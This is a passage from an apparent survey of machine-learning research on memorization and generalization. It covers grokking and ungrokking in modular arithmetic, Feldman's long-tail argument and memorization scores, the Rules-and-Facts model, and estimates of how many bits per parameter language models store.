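Varma and colleagues argue that weight decay favors the rule because the rule costs less in weights. They call a mechanism inside a network a circuit, and they say that one circuit is more efficient than another if it produces equally large logits with a smaller weight norm. With weight decay, training minimizes

$$\text{cross-entropy} + \frac{\alpha}{2}\lVert\theta\rVert^2$$

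where θ is the list of all the weights and α sets the strength of the penalty. Suppose that the rule can give the right answers a logit of 10 with a norm of 20, while memorization needs a norm of 30. The cross-entropy on the training set is the same, but the penalty is 200α for the rule and 450α for memorization. Gradient descent can therefore keep lowering the total by strengthening the rule and weakening memorization. Grokking also requires the rule to develop more slowly. If it developed as fast as memorization, the network would generalize from the start.

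Memorization should take more weight as the dataset grows. A network barely has to change for a new training example it already gets right, but it needs more weight to store the answer to one it gets wrong. The rule gets every new example right, so the weight it needs stays constant, while memorization needs more with nearly every addition. Memorization should therefore need less weight than the rule for a handful of examples, and more above some critical dataset size.

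Varma and colleagues tested this on addition modulo 113. They trained networks on random labels, as Zhang and colleagues had in 2016, so that the networks could only memorize. To get networks that used only the rule, they trained on large datasets and checked that over 95% of the size of the logits came from the expected waves. As the dataset grew, the memorizing networks needed a larger norm to reach the same logit, while the networks using the rule did not. But results varied a lot between random starts, and some memorizing networks were more efficient than some that used the rule.

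### Losing the rule when the dataset shrinks

The theory also predicts that a network that has grokked will lose the rule if it then trains on a dataset below the critical size, because memorization becomes the more efficient solution again. Varma and colleagues call this ungrokking. They trained networks on all the pairs until the networks had learned the rule, then continued training them on a small subset. The networks already had every answer in the subset right, and it contained no new examples that could have overwritten what they had learned. Training accuracy stayed at 100%, but with small enough subsets, accuracy on the remaining pairs fell to nearly zero.

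This final accuracy changed sharply at a certain subset size. As the theory had predicted, that size did not depend on the strength of weight decay, because the strength doesn't affect which circuit is more efficient. The same pattern appeared in most of nine other arithmetic and symmetry tasks.

Near the critical dataset size, the theory allows training to settle either on one of the circuits or on a mixture that generalizes only partly. To look for mixtures, Varma and colleagues trained 200 networks on datasets of 1,500 to 2,050 pairs. Long after fitting the training set, at least six ended up with middling test accuracy, including one at 83%. Many others stayed at a middling accuracy for millions of epochs before generalizing fully.

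Ungrokking is strong evidence for the theory because nobody had reported it before the theory predicted it. But the theory depends on weight decay, and the best-known run by Power and colleagues used none. Varma and colleagues suspect that gradient descent itself has a similar but weaker preference for efficient circuits. They also call the single critical size an oversimplification. A network starting from random weights needed about 2,000 pairs to reach 70% test accuracy, but networks that had already learned the rule kept that accuracy with only 800 to 1,000.

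One of Nanda and colleagues' results is also hard to reconcile with the theory. With a modulus of 53 and about 840 training pairs, their networks never generalized at the usual weight decay, but they did when it was five times as strong. The stronger decay may only have sped up generalization that would have happened at the usual decay with longer training.

The evidence is also incomplete, because only the rule has been read from the weights. Varma and colleagues say they don't understand the memorizing algorithm, and they measure it as whatever remains in the logits after subtracting the waves. It may well be something other than a table with one entry per example, which is what the handwritten solution uses.

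### A rule and its exceptions in one network

Wrong answers in the training set make it easier to tell a lookup solution from the rule, because the rule can't produce them. In *To grok or not to grok*, Doshi, Das and colleagues (2023) trained perceptrons with 500 hidden units on half of the table for addition modulo 97. In their main example, they replaced about 1,650 of the 4,704 training answers (35%) with random numbers.

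Without regularization, the network fitted nearly all the training answers, including the random ones, and still got nearly every test pair right. In the 2016 experiment, by contrast, test error rose steadily as Zhang and colleagues corrupted more labels.

Doshi and colleagues could tell which hidden units took part in the rule, because those units have weights that rise and fall in regular waves. To measure this, they decomposed each unit's weights into waves and calculated the inverse participation ratio. If u₁, u₂ and so on are the strengths of the waves, the ratio is

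$$\text{IPR} = \frac{\sum_j u_j^4}{\left(\sum_j u_j^2\right)^2}$$

The ratio is 1/4 for four waves of equal strength and 1 for a single wave. In the trained network, the units fell into two groups, one with high ratios and one with low.

The researchers then removed units one at a time. When they started with the lowest ratios, accuracy on the random answers fell steadily, while accuracy on the correct training answers and the test pairs stayed high. Starting with the highest ratios preserved accuracy on the random answers but reduced it on the test pairs and the correct training answers, so the network can't have been storing all the correct training answers individually. Maini and colleagues had to design a special training method to separate memorized labels from the rest of an image classifier, but here the separation arose in ordinary training.

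Adding weight decay removed the exceptions during training:

| Weight decay | Training accuracy | Test accuracy | Answers to the corrupted pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Near 100% | Near 100% | The random answers |
| 5 | Between 65% and 100% | Near 100% | Some random, some true |
| 15 | About 65% | Near 100% | The true answers |
| 20 | Chance | Chance | Neither, because the weights have collapsed |

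With a weight decay of 15, the network's training accuracy is 35 points lower than its test accuracy, because it gives the true sums where the training set has wrong ones. Choosing by lowest training loss would select the network that had also memorized the errors.

Weight decay and dropout reached this result by turning the memorizing units into units that help compute the rule. Batch normalization left the memorizing units in place but reduced their outputs. In one-layer transformers and three-layer perceptrons, weight decay still worked, but dropout mostly produced networks that neither generalized nor fitted all the wrong answers, and batch normalization only let the rule and the exceptions coexist.

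### A race between memorizing and generalizing

Grokking requires a network to memorize first, and not every network does. In *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?*, Song and Ye (2026) found that grokking begins at a larger network size than is needed to memorize the training set, because many networks with enough capacity still generalize without delay. Song and Ye propose that speed matters as well as capacity.

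They trained transformers of many sizes on half of the table for modular division, for ten prime moduli between 97 and 139. For each size, they compared the number of epochs a network needs to reach 99% accuracy on the held-out half (the generalization time) with the number it needs to reach 99% training accuracy on a random dataset containing the same amount of information (the memorization time). A dataset of n labels with V possible values contains n log₂ V bits. With a modulus of 113, the training set has 6,328 pairs and about 43,300 bits.

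In separate runs on random data, the networks could store about 0.785 bits per weight (a later section explains the method). At that rate, memorizing 43,300 bits takes about 55,000 weights. For several of the moduli, the smallest networks that got nearly all the answers right were slightly too small to memorize the training set, so they must have compressed it.

Larger networks were faster both at memorizing the data and at finding the rule, but memorization time fell more steeply with size. Small networks therefore found the rule before they could have memorized the data, while large ones memorized first and then grokked. The size at which the two times were equal closely tracked the size at which all ten random starts began to show a delay, with a rank correlation of 0.988 across the ten moduli. The absolute sizes matched less well, since grokking typically began at a size about 32% below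 the one at which the times were equal.

The memorization time depended mainly on how full the network was. If f is the number of bits in the dataset divided by the network's capacity, the time in epochs was roughly

$$T_{\text{mem}} \approx 12.07\, e^{11.11 f}$$

The formula gives about 37 epochs when the dataset would fill a tenth of the capacity and about 3,100 when it would fill half. Song and Ye offer it as a description of their data, which covered values of f from 0.018 to 0.513. They left out 1,076 runs that did not finish memorizing in time. A second fit over a selected range has an exponent of 15.5 instead of 11.11, so the constants aren't well settled.

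Song and Ye used the second fit, along with one for the generalization time, to predict that the two curves would no longer cross above a modulus of about 168, because the training set grows with the square of the modulus and this slows memorization. No network of any size should then grok consistently. The boundary was less exact in their experiments, which still produced five cases of consistent grokking at moduli of 173, 181 and 191, but none at 193, 197 or 199. Nanda and colleagues had similarly found that their networks generalized immediately at a modulus of 401.

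Several caveats apply to the match between the predicted and observed sizes. The two are not fully independent, because both come partly from the same accuracy curves. The random datasets had random inputs as well as random labels, and Song and Ye point out that datasets with equal numbers of bits need not be equally hard to fit. They measured training accuracy during each epoch, with dropout on. Measuring it after the epoch with dropout off would make the memorization times 2 to 14 times shorter, which would move the crossing point. When they varied the weight decay, the gap between the crossing point and the start of grokking ranged from about 30% to almost 80%.

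### Two algorithms with perfect accuracy

Networks that have grokked don't all use the same algorithm. *The Clock and the Pizza* describes two for addition modulo 59. The clock, which Nanda and colleagues found, places the numbers on a circle and adds the angles of the two inputs. The pizza also places the numbers on a circle, but it takes the midpoint between the two inputs and computes the answer from the midpoint's direction.

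With a modulus of 5, for example, three unordered pairs add up to 2. 1 + 1 and 0 + 2 both have midpoints at 72 degrees, and 3 + 4 has its midpoint at 252 degrees, directly opposite. All three midpoints therefore lie on one line through the center, and each answer has its own line. Doubling either angle gives 144 degrees, the angle for 2.

The midpoints are at different distances from the center, and this distance affects the logits:

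$$\text{clock: } \cos\big(w(a+b-c)\big), \qquad \text{pizza: } \left|\cos\frac{w(a-b)}{2}\right| \cos\big(w(a+b-c)\big)$$

Here w is the angle between neighboring numbers. The clock gives the right answer a logit of 1 for all three pairs. The pizza gives it 1 for 1 + 1, 0.81 for 3 + 4 and 0.31 for 0 + 2. All three pairs have the same answer, but the pizza's logit for it is lower when the inputs are farther apart on the circle. If the inputs are opposite each other, their midpoint is at the center and has no direction. Networks make up for this by combining several circles, because inputs that are far apart on one can be close together on another. In the main example, one circle got 32.8% of the pairs right and three together got 91.4%.

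The extra factor makes it possible to tell which algorithm a network uses. When the researchers isolated single circles in a transformer with constant attention, the pizza formula explained about 99% of the variation in the logits, and the clock formula about 75%. In a standard transformer, the logits didn't depend on the distance between the inputs in this way. As the researchers increased the strength of attention, networks switched from the pizza to the clock. This makes sense, because the clock has to multiply its inputs together, which attention can do, while the pizza needs only absolute values, which are easy to build from ReLUs.

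These two algorithms don't cover most of the networks. Among the one-layer transformers that reached 100% accuracy on held-out pairs, only about a third arranged the numbers in circles. Among those with two to four layers, about a tenth did. The others placed the numbers along lines or more complicated curves, and the researchers left those algorithms for later work. Some of these differences may disappear in a more abstract description. But someone who knows only that a network has perfect accuracy can't predict where it will be least confident, or what will happen if part of it is removed.

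### How far the arithmetic results carry

Researchers have also seen grokking outside arithmetic and in deep networks other than transformers, though only on a limited number of classification tasks, as *Beyond Progress Measures* (2025) notes.

In *Grokking Beyond Neural Networks*, Miller, O'Neill and Bui (2023) found grokking in linear regression and Gaussian processes, which have no circuits of the kind Nanda and colleagues traced. In *Omnigrok*, Liu, Michaud and Tegmark (2022) produced grokking on images, language and molecules, and eliminated it on arithmetic. So a delay before generalization doesn't by itself show that a network has replaced a lookup table with an exact algorithm.

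The delay also depends on training repeatedly on limited data. Nanda and colleagues trained a small transformer to add five-digit numbers, with new examples at every step. The same pair almost never appeared twice, so training loss and test loss fell together. When they used only 700 examples, the same task produced grokking.

The safest general conclusion from these networks is that training loss can stay flat and training accuracy perfect while the way a network reaches its answers changes greatly, whether from lookup to rule or the reverse. The results don't show how often such changes happen in larger networks, or whether anyone could detect them there. Nanda and colleagues needed a lot of manual work to analyze one small transformer, and their measures apply only to its task.

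Larger networks may not have two such distinct solutions. Varma and colleagues note that the sharp change in modular arithmetic depends on having no solutions between inefficient memorization, which is learned quickly, and an efficient rule, which is learned slowly. A language model has to learn spelling, grammar, arithmetic and much else, and they expect the circuits for these to develop at many different speeds and vary widely in efficiency.

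## Real data that mix rules with exceptions

A network that has learned the rule for modular addition no longer needs its memorized answers. But photographs and text follow no single rule, and some kinds of example are so rare that they appear only once in a training set. Feldman (2019) argued in *Does Learning Require Memorization?* that a learner must then memorize labels to reach the lowest possible error on new examples, even though some will turn out to be useless or wrong. If he is right, a network that generalizes well may also have memorized many labels.

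### Why fitting rare examples can pay

Feldman treats each class as a mixture of subtypes, such as the different species and poses in bird photographs. He assumes that a learner can't reliably predict a subtype's label before seeing an example of it, and isn't given each subtype's frequency in advance.

Suppose a training set has 100 examples from the population below, and each subtype has one of two labels, chosen by a coin toss:

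| Kind of subtype | Number of subtypes | Frequency of each | Share of population | Subtypes expected exactly once in training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common | 5 | 10% | 50% | Almost none |
| Uncommon | 25 | 1% | 25% | 9 |
| Very rare | 2,500 | 0.01% | 25% | 25 |

About 34 of the 100 examples are singletons, the only ones of their subtype. A learner that fits every training example and guesses on unseen subtypes has an error of about 17.0% on new examples. If it also guesses on the singletons' subtypes, its error is about 21.7%. Nearly all of the difference comes from the 9 uncommon subtypes, since the 25 very rare ones together account for only about 0.1 points. A learner could safely ignore those 25, but it can't tell from the training set which they are, because every singleton appears exactly once.

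Feldman proved a general version of this for correctly labeled data:

$$\text{error} \ge \text{lowest possible error} + \tau_1 \times \text{expected number of singletons fitted wrongly}$$

$$\tau_1 = \frac{\mathbb{E}[\alpha^2(1-\alpha)^{n-1}]}{\mathbb{E}[\alpha(1-\alpha)^{n-1}]}$$

Here α is the frequency of a subtype, n is the number of training examples, and the averages run over the possible frequencies. The chance that a subtype appears exactly once is proportional to α(1 − α)^(n−1), so τ₁ is the average frequency of a subtype that has appeared once, about 0.28% in the example. Guessing gets about 17 singletons wrong, which raises the error rate by 17 × 0.28%, or about 4.7 percentage points.

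When subtype frequencies are realistic, a learner that doesn't fit singletons, the training examples that are the only ones of their subtype, can have a much higher error. Feldman calculates the increase for 50,000 training examples and 50,000 subtypes, where the i-th most common subtype has a frequency proportional to 1/i. About 17% of the examples are singletons. With ten equally common classes, the lowest possible error is about 15%, and a learner that doesn't fit the singletons has an error about 7 percentage points higher.

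Ignoring singletons raises test error noticeably only if enough subtypes have frequencies near 1/n. Without the uncommon subtypes in the table, almost every singleton would come from a very rare subtype, and ignoring them all would barely raise test error.

Fitting an example can improve generalization only if it also changes the answers to other examples of its subtype. Feldman notes that changing a classifier's answers only on the exact training points would change its training error without affecting generalization. The nearest-neighbor method applies a training example's answer to similar inputs, and he argues that deep networks probably do too.

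### Mislabeled singletons

The same reasoning applies to wrong labels. If 10% of the labels in the two-label example are wrong, a singleton's label is still right with probability 0.9, so the learner does best to fit every singleton, including the mislabeled ones. The added error from not fitting a singleton falls to 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8 times its previous value. For a common subtype, the other examples show the right label, and memorizing a wrong one can be harmful.

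The argument therefore works best when few labels are wrong and most of the errors are on unusual examples. The 2025 survey *Trustworthy Machine Learning via Memorization and the Granular Long-Tail* warns that memorization may hurt performance when many labels are wrong. According to the survey, it is also unclear how far the theoretical results extend to more typical datasets.

### The leave-one-out score

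To make "memorized" precise, Feldman compares what happens when a training example is present with what happens when it is missing. For a training procedure A, a dataset S and an example i with input x_i and label y_i, the score is

$$\text{mem}(i) = \Pr_{h\sim A(S)}[h(x_i)=y_i] - \Pr_{h\sim A(S\setminus i)}[h(x_i)=y_i]$$

where h is a trained network and S∖i is the dataset without example i. The probabilities cover the randomness of training, such as the starting weights.

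Suppose two training pictures have the label "cat", but one shows an ordinary cat and the other shows a dog. A trained network gives "cat" a probability of 0.999 for both, so both have a loss of 0.001. Each picture's score is how often networks trained with it label it "cat", minus how often networks trained without it do. Networks trained without the cat picture still recognize the cat because they have seen many others, so its score is 1 − 1 = 0. Networks trained without the dog picture call it a dog, so its score is 1 − 0 = 1. The loss can't show this difference because it comes from a network trained on both pictures.

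A left-out example is new to the network, so the average score over a training set is, in expectation, about equal to the generalization gap. In the 2016 experiment, Small Inception's gap was about 14 points with true labels and 90 with random ones, which corresponds to average scores of about 0.14 and 0.90. By this definition, the network trained on true labels had also memorized some of them.

The score is a property of a training procedure and a dataset, so one set of trained weights is not enough to determine it.

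### Estimating the scores with thousands of networks

Removing one example at a time from 50,000 would take millions of training runs. Feldman and Zhang (2020), in *What Neural Networks Memorize and Why*, instead trained each network on a random 70% of the data, so the same runs provide scores for every image. They trained 4,000 ResNet-50s for CIFAR-100 and 2,000 for ImageNet. Each CIFAR-100 image was in the training data of about 2,800 networks and missing from about 1,200. Its estimated score is the share of the first group that classified it correctly minus the share of the second group that did.

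On ImageNet, about 32% of the training images scored at least 0.3. On CIFAR-100, 18,099 of the 50,000 images, or 36%, scored above 0.25. The high-scoring images were a mix of unusual, ambiguous and mislabeled ones.

Feldman and Zhang then retrained networks without the images with high memorization scores, which made up 32% of ImageNet. Test accuracy fell by about 3.4 points, compared with about 2.6 when they removed the same number of random images. The memorized images were therefore useful on the whole, even though some had wrong labels. But they were only modestly more useful than random images, and removing almost a third of the dataset had little effect on accuracy in either case.

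*An Empirical Study of Memorization in NLP* (2022) describes a similar test on text, with a similar result. It estimates memorization with an approximation that avoids retraining. It reports that removing the most memorized training examples lowers test accuracy more than removing the same number of random ones.

### Rare training images that help with particular test images

More specifically, the theory predicts that memorizing a rare valid example should help with new examples of the same subtype and with little else. Feldman and Zhang looked for pairs of a memorized training image and a test image of the same class in which training on the first raised accuracy on the second by at least 15 percentage points. They found 1,015 pairs on CIFAR-100 and 1,641 on ImageNet, involving 8.9% and 2.9% of the test images, respectively. Most of those test images depended this strongly on only one training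 image.

On CIFAR-100, they trained 100 networks on the full training set and 100 without the training images in these pairs, of which there are at most 1,015. Average test accuracy fell from 76.06% to 73.52% when the images were removed. On the 888 test images in the pairs, it fell from 72.14% to 45.38%, which accounts for 2.38 of the 2.54 points lost. The removed images had therefore helped almost exclusively on the test images they resembled, as the theory predicts.

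Feldman and Zhang report that pairs with influences above 40 points were almost always near-duplicates or photographs taken in the same session. Such pairs are artifacts of how people collected the data, particularly in CIFAR-100, but more than 80% of the influences were 40 points or less.

The pairs also include only a small part of what the networks memorized. On ImageNet, about 410,000 images had memorization scores of at least 0.3, and at most about one in 250 of them strongly affected a particular test image. *SoK* (2023), a survey, notes that networks probably memorize all the examples from rare subtypes, but that not all of these affect a test example. Some of the other memorized images may have effects too small to detect individually, or there may be no similar image among the 50,000 test images. The pairs are evidence that some memorization is useful, but not that most of it is.

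### Does limiting memorization lower accuracy?

Feldman also points to differentially private training, which limits how much any single example can affect the network and so prevents it from memorizing individual labels. In results he cites, this training lowered accuracy from 99.2% to 98% on MNIST and from 92.8% to 82.7% on SVHN. Such methods usually add noise during training, which can lower accuracy for other reasons too. Still, the examples that the resulting networks get wrong tend to be unusual, as the theory suggests.

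Arpit and colleagues found that dropout makes random labels harder to fit without lowering held-out accuracy, which seems to conflict with Feldman's view that memorizing exceptions helps accuracy. Feldman replies that almost all the regularized networks in their experiments still reached near-perfect training accuracy on true labels, with a test accuracy of at most 78%, so they must have memorized many true labels. A regularizer can make it harder to memorize a whole random dataset while leaving the network enough capacity to memorize the exceptions in a real one.

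The effect of suppressing memorization also seems to depend on the data. Becker and colleagues' penalty on detail about individual images helped on ImageNet but hurt on CIFAR-100.

### Objections and later estimates

Training on 70% subsets makes the scores somewhat too high, because a left-out image is harder to predict than it would be if the network had trained on all the other images. Networks trained on the subsets reached 72.3% test accuracy on CIFAR-100, compared with 75.9% for a network trained on the full set. The smaller training sets probably raise the average score by only a few hundredths.

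*Memorization Through the Lens of Curvature of Loss Function Around Samples* (2023) ranks images by how sharply the loss bends around them. Of the 60 top-ranked CIFAR-100 images, 36 belonged to duplicated pairs with conflicting labels, which Feldman and Zhang's scores had missed. The paper suggests that Feldman and Zhang stopped training their networks before the networks had memorized everything. Even with longer training, two exact copies with conflicting labels couldn't both score 1 when both are in the training set, because a network can't give the same picture two labels.

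*What is the role of memorization in Continual Learning?* (2025) reports that the scores vary with the number of classes, the size of the dataset and the architecture. A figure such as 32% therefore describes one way of training on one dataset. Feldman and Zhang did, however, find similar scores for several architectures on CIFAR-100, especially those with similar accuracy.

In *The Privacy Onion Effect*, Carlini, Papernot and colleagues (2022) removed the training examples most vulnerable to a privacy attack, and others that had been safe became vulnerable. If memorization works the same way, deleting the memorized examples won't leave a dataset that a network can learn without memorizing.

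Becker and colleagues object to the definition itself, arguing that Feldman's score really measures generalization because it depends on how well the rest of the data predicts an example. The score is meant to depend on this, but as a result, a low score doesn't rule out that the network stored details of the example. A network could store enough detail to recognize an ordinary cat photograph even if it would have classified the photograph correctly without training on it.

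### The Rules-and-Facts model

Feldman argues that memorizing an example helps because a new example may belong to the same subtype. Some facts, such as the capital of France, are worth memorizing even if they never help with anything else. *The Rules-and-Facts Model for Simultaneous Generalization and Memorization in Neural Networks* (Farné, Boncoraglio and Zdeborová, 2026) studies a problem that includes both rules and such facts and is simple enough to solve mathematically.

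Each input x is a list of d random numbers from a bell curve. A hidden list of weights, w⋆, defines the rule, and a fraction ε of the labels ignore it:

$$y = \begin{cases} \text{sign}(w_\star \cdot x) & \text{with probability } 1-\varepsilon \text{ (rule)} \\ +1 \text{ or } -1 \text{ at random} & \text{with probability } \varepsilon \text{ (fact)} \end{cases}$$

The learner sees n examples but not w⋆, and it doesn't know which labels are facts. Farné and colleagues measure two errors:

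- The memorization error is the share of facts in the training set that the learner gets wrong.
- The generalization error is the share of new inputs on which the learner disagrees with the rule.

A learner that learned only the rule would have a generalization error of 0 and a memorization error of 50%, because the rule matches half of the random labels by chance. A lookup table that gave random answers on new inputs would have a generalization error of 50% and a memorization error of 0. The training data are the same as in a standard problem with noisy labels, but here the learner has to reproduce the noisy labels as well as learn the rule despite them.

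### When one model can do both

A linear classifier can't both learn the rule and memorize the facts well, because it has only one set of d weights for the two tasks. Increasing the regularization strength λ reduces its error on new inputs up to a point but raises its error on the facts. Farné and colleagues found no value of λ at which both errors were reasonably low.

More capacity helps. They added a hidden layer with fixed random weights and trained only the output weights. As they widened this layer relative to d, the model could combine lower values of the two errors, and with enough units it could fit every fact. In the limit of infinite width it becomes a kernel method, which predicts an input's label from its similarity to every training input. For the purposes of their analysis, the similarity function, or kernel, reduces to

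$$K(\rho) = \mu_1^2\,\rho + \mu_\star^2\,\rho^2, \qquad \rho = \frac{x\cdot x'}{d}$$

With d = 10,000, |ρ| is typically about 0.01 for two unrelated inputs, so ρ² is about 0.0001. For an input compared with itself, both are about 1. The first term therefore connects different examples and represents the rule. The second acts almost only between a training example and itself, so it can correct one answer while barely affecting the others. This closely resembles Bartlett and colleagues' split between a simple part and a spiky part.

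The second term also affects how well the model learns the rule. With squared error as the loss, predictions on new inputs depend on λ and μ⋆² only through their sum, because both make the model rely less on individual labels when it estimates the rule. But λ does this by letting the model miss its training labels, while μ⋆² lets it keep them. The generalization error is lowest when

$$\lambda + \mu_\star^2 = \mu_1^2\left(\frac{\pi}{2(1-\varepsilon)^2} - 1\right)$$

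For ε = 0.1 and μ₁² = 1, the right side is 0.94. This gives three cases:

| μ⋆² | Best λ for the rule | Generalization error | Facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.44 | Lowest for these kernels | Some forgotten |
| 0.94 | Almost 0 | Lowest for these kernels | All remembered |
| 2 | Almost 0 | Higher | All remembered |

One kernel therefore achieves both aims. The memorizing term has to be larger when there are more facts, and at ε = 0.5 the best μ⋆² is 5.3. On this scale, μ⋆² is only 0.36 for the ReLU kernel and 0.09 for the kernel of a smooth S-shaped unit. Both kernels need extra regularization to learn the rule as well as possible, and the S-shaped unit's kernel needs more. In Farné and colleagues' calculations, the ReLU kernel could memorize nearly all the facts while generalizing well, but the S-shaped unit's kernel could not.

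With the hinge loss, however, which is zero for examples that the model already gets right by a sufficient margin, the model forgets some facts when the kernel and λ are chosen to generalize best. Memorizing may also hurt generalization, though the effect shows up only with a lot of data. With squared error, once the dataset is large enough, ten times as many examples cut the generalization error to about 32% of its previous value, whereas the best possible method for learning the rule would cut it to 10%. Farné and colleagues leave open whether any network can match that method and still remember the facts.

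### Cats, dogs and automobiles

The kernels in this theory use fixed features, while ordinary networks learn theirs. To test whether this difference matters, Farné and colleagues built a version of the problem from CIFAR-10. Images of cats and dogs kept their true labels and served as the rule. Another 1,228 images, all of automobiles, got random labels and served as the facts. They made up a fifth of the 6,144 training images. The test set contained only cats and dogs.

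They trained convolutional networks with no regularization, froze the features and refitted the output weights with different values of λ. With random, untrained features, the λ that worked best on new cats and dogs made the model fail to reproduce many of the automobiles' random labels. Features from a trained two-layer network reduced this conflict. With features from a four-layer network, the model still gave every automobile its random label at the λ with the lowest test error.

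This doesn't show that depth was responsible, as Farné and colleagues acknowledge. The task may also be easier than the mathematical model, where facts and rule-following examples look alike. In the task, a network can learn to tell automobiles from animals and treat the two groups differently. The test would be harder if the exceptions were also cats and dogs.

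## Language models: how much is stored, and in which weights

A language model trains on text by predicting each token (a word or piece of a word) from the tokens before it. Its loss is the same cross-entropy that image classifiers use, with one class for every token in the vocabulary. Ordinary text mixes rules with exceptions, and nobody can say exactly which sentences follow from a rule. To measure how much a model can store, researchers have therefore followed the 2016 experiment and trained models on data that contain no rule.

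### Counting memorized bits

In *How much do language models memorize?*, Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025) trained transformers on sequences of uniformly random tokens. No sequence contains information about another, so a model can predict a sequence better than chance only by storing information about it.

Cross-entropy makes it possible to count what the model has stored. If a model gives the correct token a probability p, a code based on its predictions needs −log₂ p bits to record that token. The codelength ℓ(x) of a sequence x is the sum of these costs. With 2,048 possible tokens, a model that has stored nothing needs 11 bits per token, or 704 bits for a sequence of 64 tokens. The number of memorized bits is therefore

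$$m(x) = \max\big(0,\ 704 - \ell(x)\big)$$

If the trained model gives every correct token a probability of one half, the sequence takes only 64 bits to encode, and the model has memorized the other 640 of the original 704 bits.

On random sequences, the training loss measures memorization, because the loss without memorization is known exactly. Morris and colleagues estimated the capacity of GPT-style models by training them on larger and larger datasets until the total number of memorized bits stopped growing. The models reached about 3.6 bits per parameter, or weight.

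Doubling the precision of each weight from 16 to 32 bits raised capacity by only 9%, from 3.51 to 3.83 bits per parameter. Most of the bits in a weight therefore hold no retrievable information about the training data.

At 3.6 bits per parameter, a model with a billion parameters can store 3.6 billion bits, or 450 megabytes. That is enough for about 5.1 million of the random sequences, or 327 million tokens. If the model trained on a trillion tokens of text, its capacity would be 0.0036 bits per token, far too little to store every passage separately.

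A billion-parameter model could still store some passages in full. *Meta-memorization and memorization scaling laws in transformers* (Nguyen, Norman and Reddy, 2026) cites evidence that commercial language models can reproduce much of the first *Harry Potter* book. Even at 11 bits per token, a book of 100,000 tokens would take up 0.03% of the billion-parameter model's capacity.

### When real text exceeds capacity

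A model trained on real text can lower the codelength of a training sentence either by storing that sentence or by learning the language. Morris and colleagues distinguish unintended memorization, the information a model contains about its particular dataset, from generalization, the information it contains about the process that produced the data.

Suppose a sentence takes 100 bits to encode with a model that has no information about English, 40 bits with an excellent model of English that was not trained on the sentence, and 30 bits with the trained model. Of the 70 bits saved, 60 count as generalization and 10 as unintended memorization. This split depends on the second model, which serves as the reference. If the best available model of English needed 50 bits, the same sentence would seem to have 20 memorized bits.

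When Morris and colleagues trained language models on real text, the models memorized more as the dataset grew, until they reached capacity. With more data, unintended memorization fell and the models began to generalize. A model with a million parameters can hold about 3.6 million bits, which is 360 bits per passage for 10,000 passages but only 3.6 for a million. Learning a pattern that helps predict many passages then lowers the loss more than storing any one of them.

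The 2025 abstract called this change grokking, but the version presented at the ICML conference in 2026, *How much can language models memorize?*, dropped the word. That seems right, because the paper compares models trained on datasets of different sizes, whereas grokking happens during a single run on a fixed dataset.

A model that runs out of capacity has to compress its data, but a model can also generalize when it has unused capacity, as the small Inception network did on CIFAR-10.

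### Why the number of bits per parameter varies

Other experiments have found between 0.5 and 4 bits per parameter. Tan, Du and Feng (2026), in *How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?*, looked for the causes by changing one part of the setup at a time. A LoRA adapter is a small set of new weights that people train on top of a frozen model. It replaces a weight matrix W with

$$W + \frac{a}{r}BA$$

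where a is a fixed scale and B and A are thin matrices whose shared dimension r is the adapter's rank. For a matrix with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs, a rank-1 adapter has 2,000 weights instead of a million.

Tan and colleagues attached adapters to a small language model pre-trained on Wikipedia and trained them on random sequences. Each layer of a transformer has an attention part and a perceptron, or MLP, which processes each position separately. The table gives the stored bits per trained weight:

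| What they trained | Trained weights | After 16,000 steps | After 256,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| The whole model | 2.2 million | 3.04 | 3.95 |
| Rank-16 adapter on attention and MLPs | 197,000 | 2.91 | 3.40 |
| Rank-5 adapter on MLPs only | 38,000 | 2.61 | 3.06 |
| Rank-8 adapter on attention only | 37,000 | 1.35 | 2.03 |
| Rank-1 adapter on attention and MLPs | 12,000 | 1.70 | 2.39 |

The amount stored depended on the length of training, the placement of the weights and the rank. All the figures were still rising slowly when training ended, so they are lower bounds.

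The scale of the logits had the largest effect. On a frozen model with random weights, the rank-16 adapter stored only 0.71 bits per parameter. The random model could not produce a logit above about 3.8. With the other 2,047 logits near zero, the correct token's probability could reach only about 2%, which saves at most half of the 11 bits. When Tan and colleagues added a single trainable number that multiplied all the logits, the adapter stored 3.23 bits per parameter, more than it did on the pre-trained model, so the earlier low figure is not evidence that an adapter needs features learned in pre-training.

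The choice of which weights to count matters too. In *How Much Information Can We Fit inside a Transformer?*, Basareh, Sanjay and colleagues (2026) trained one-layer transformers on made-up facts of the form (Paris, capital of, France), with the last item chosen at random. The minimum width they found for memorizing every fact grew only with the logarithm of the number of facts.

This result seems far better than a fixed number of bits per parameter only if we ignore the embedding table, which lists the numbers that represent each token and gives each entity its own row. The largest dataset had 49,920 facts, or about 700,000 bits, and the transformer had 4,617 weights outside the table. Storing all the facts in those weights would take about 152 bits per weight, several times what a 32-bit number can hold, so most of the information must be in the table. Counting all the weights, Basareh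 and colleagues get between 2.04 and 2.19 bits per parameter for their six largest datasets.

They also tested facts with some structure, such as relations that hold in both directions. When they tuned only the learning rate and batch size, these facts needed as wide a transformer as random ones. After they also tuned weight decay and the learning rate schedule, the structured facts needed a narrower transformer than random ones for datasets of 360 facts or more. Whether a network benefits from a regularity can therefore depend on training settings, even when the data and type of loss stay the same.

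Nguyen and colleagues found that models stored 0.5 to 1 bit per parameter when trained on random sequences of zeros and ones, and Song and Ye found about 0.8 in small arithmetic transformers. Nguyen and colleagues showed the model some sequences far more often than others, and counted a sequence as 100 memorized bits once the model predicted 90% of it correctly. Nobody has worked out how much each of these choices affects the estimate. The figure of 3.6 bits per parameter is best read as a result for the GPT-style models that Morris and colleagues trained from scratch for a million steps.

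### Restoring old weights

Tan and colleagues' adapters stored more in the MLPs than in attention. Nguyen and colleagues tested the role of each directly in a one-layer transformer. They trained it on one set of random sequences for 40,000 steps, then on a new set for another 40,000, by which point it had forgotten the first set. They then restored the MLP weights saved before the switch and kept the later attention weights. The resulting model predicted the first set better than chance without further training.

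The old MLP weights must therefore have held information about the first sequences. The attention weights may have held some too, since the hybrid's accuracy was above chance but not fully restored.

The transformer also learned the second set much faster than the first, although the two had nothing in common. The largest one-layer model, with 57 million parameters, memorized some new 100-bit sequences after seeing them once. Nguyen and colleagues call this meta-memorization. It happened partly because attention had learned to represent sequences in a way that made them easy to tell apart. A linear classifier given only the attention outputs could identify more than 80% of sequences the model had never trained on. Some of what the model learned from arbitrary answers was therefore reusable, as with networks pre-trained on random image labels.

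### Sharp and flat minima

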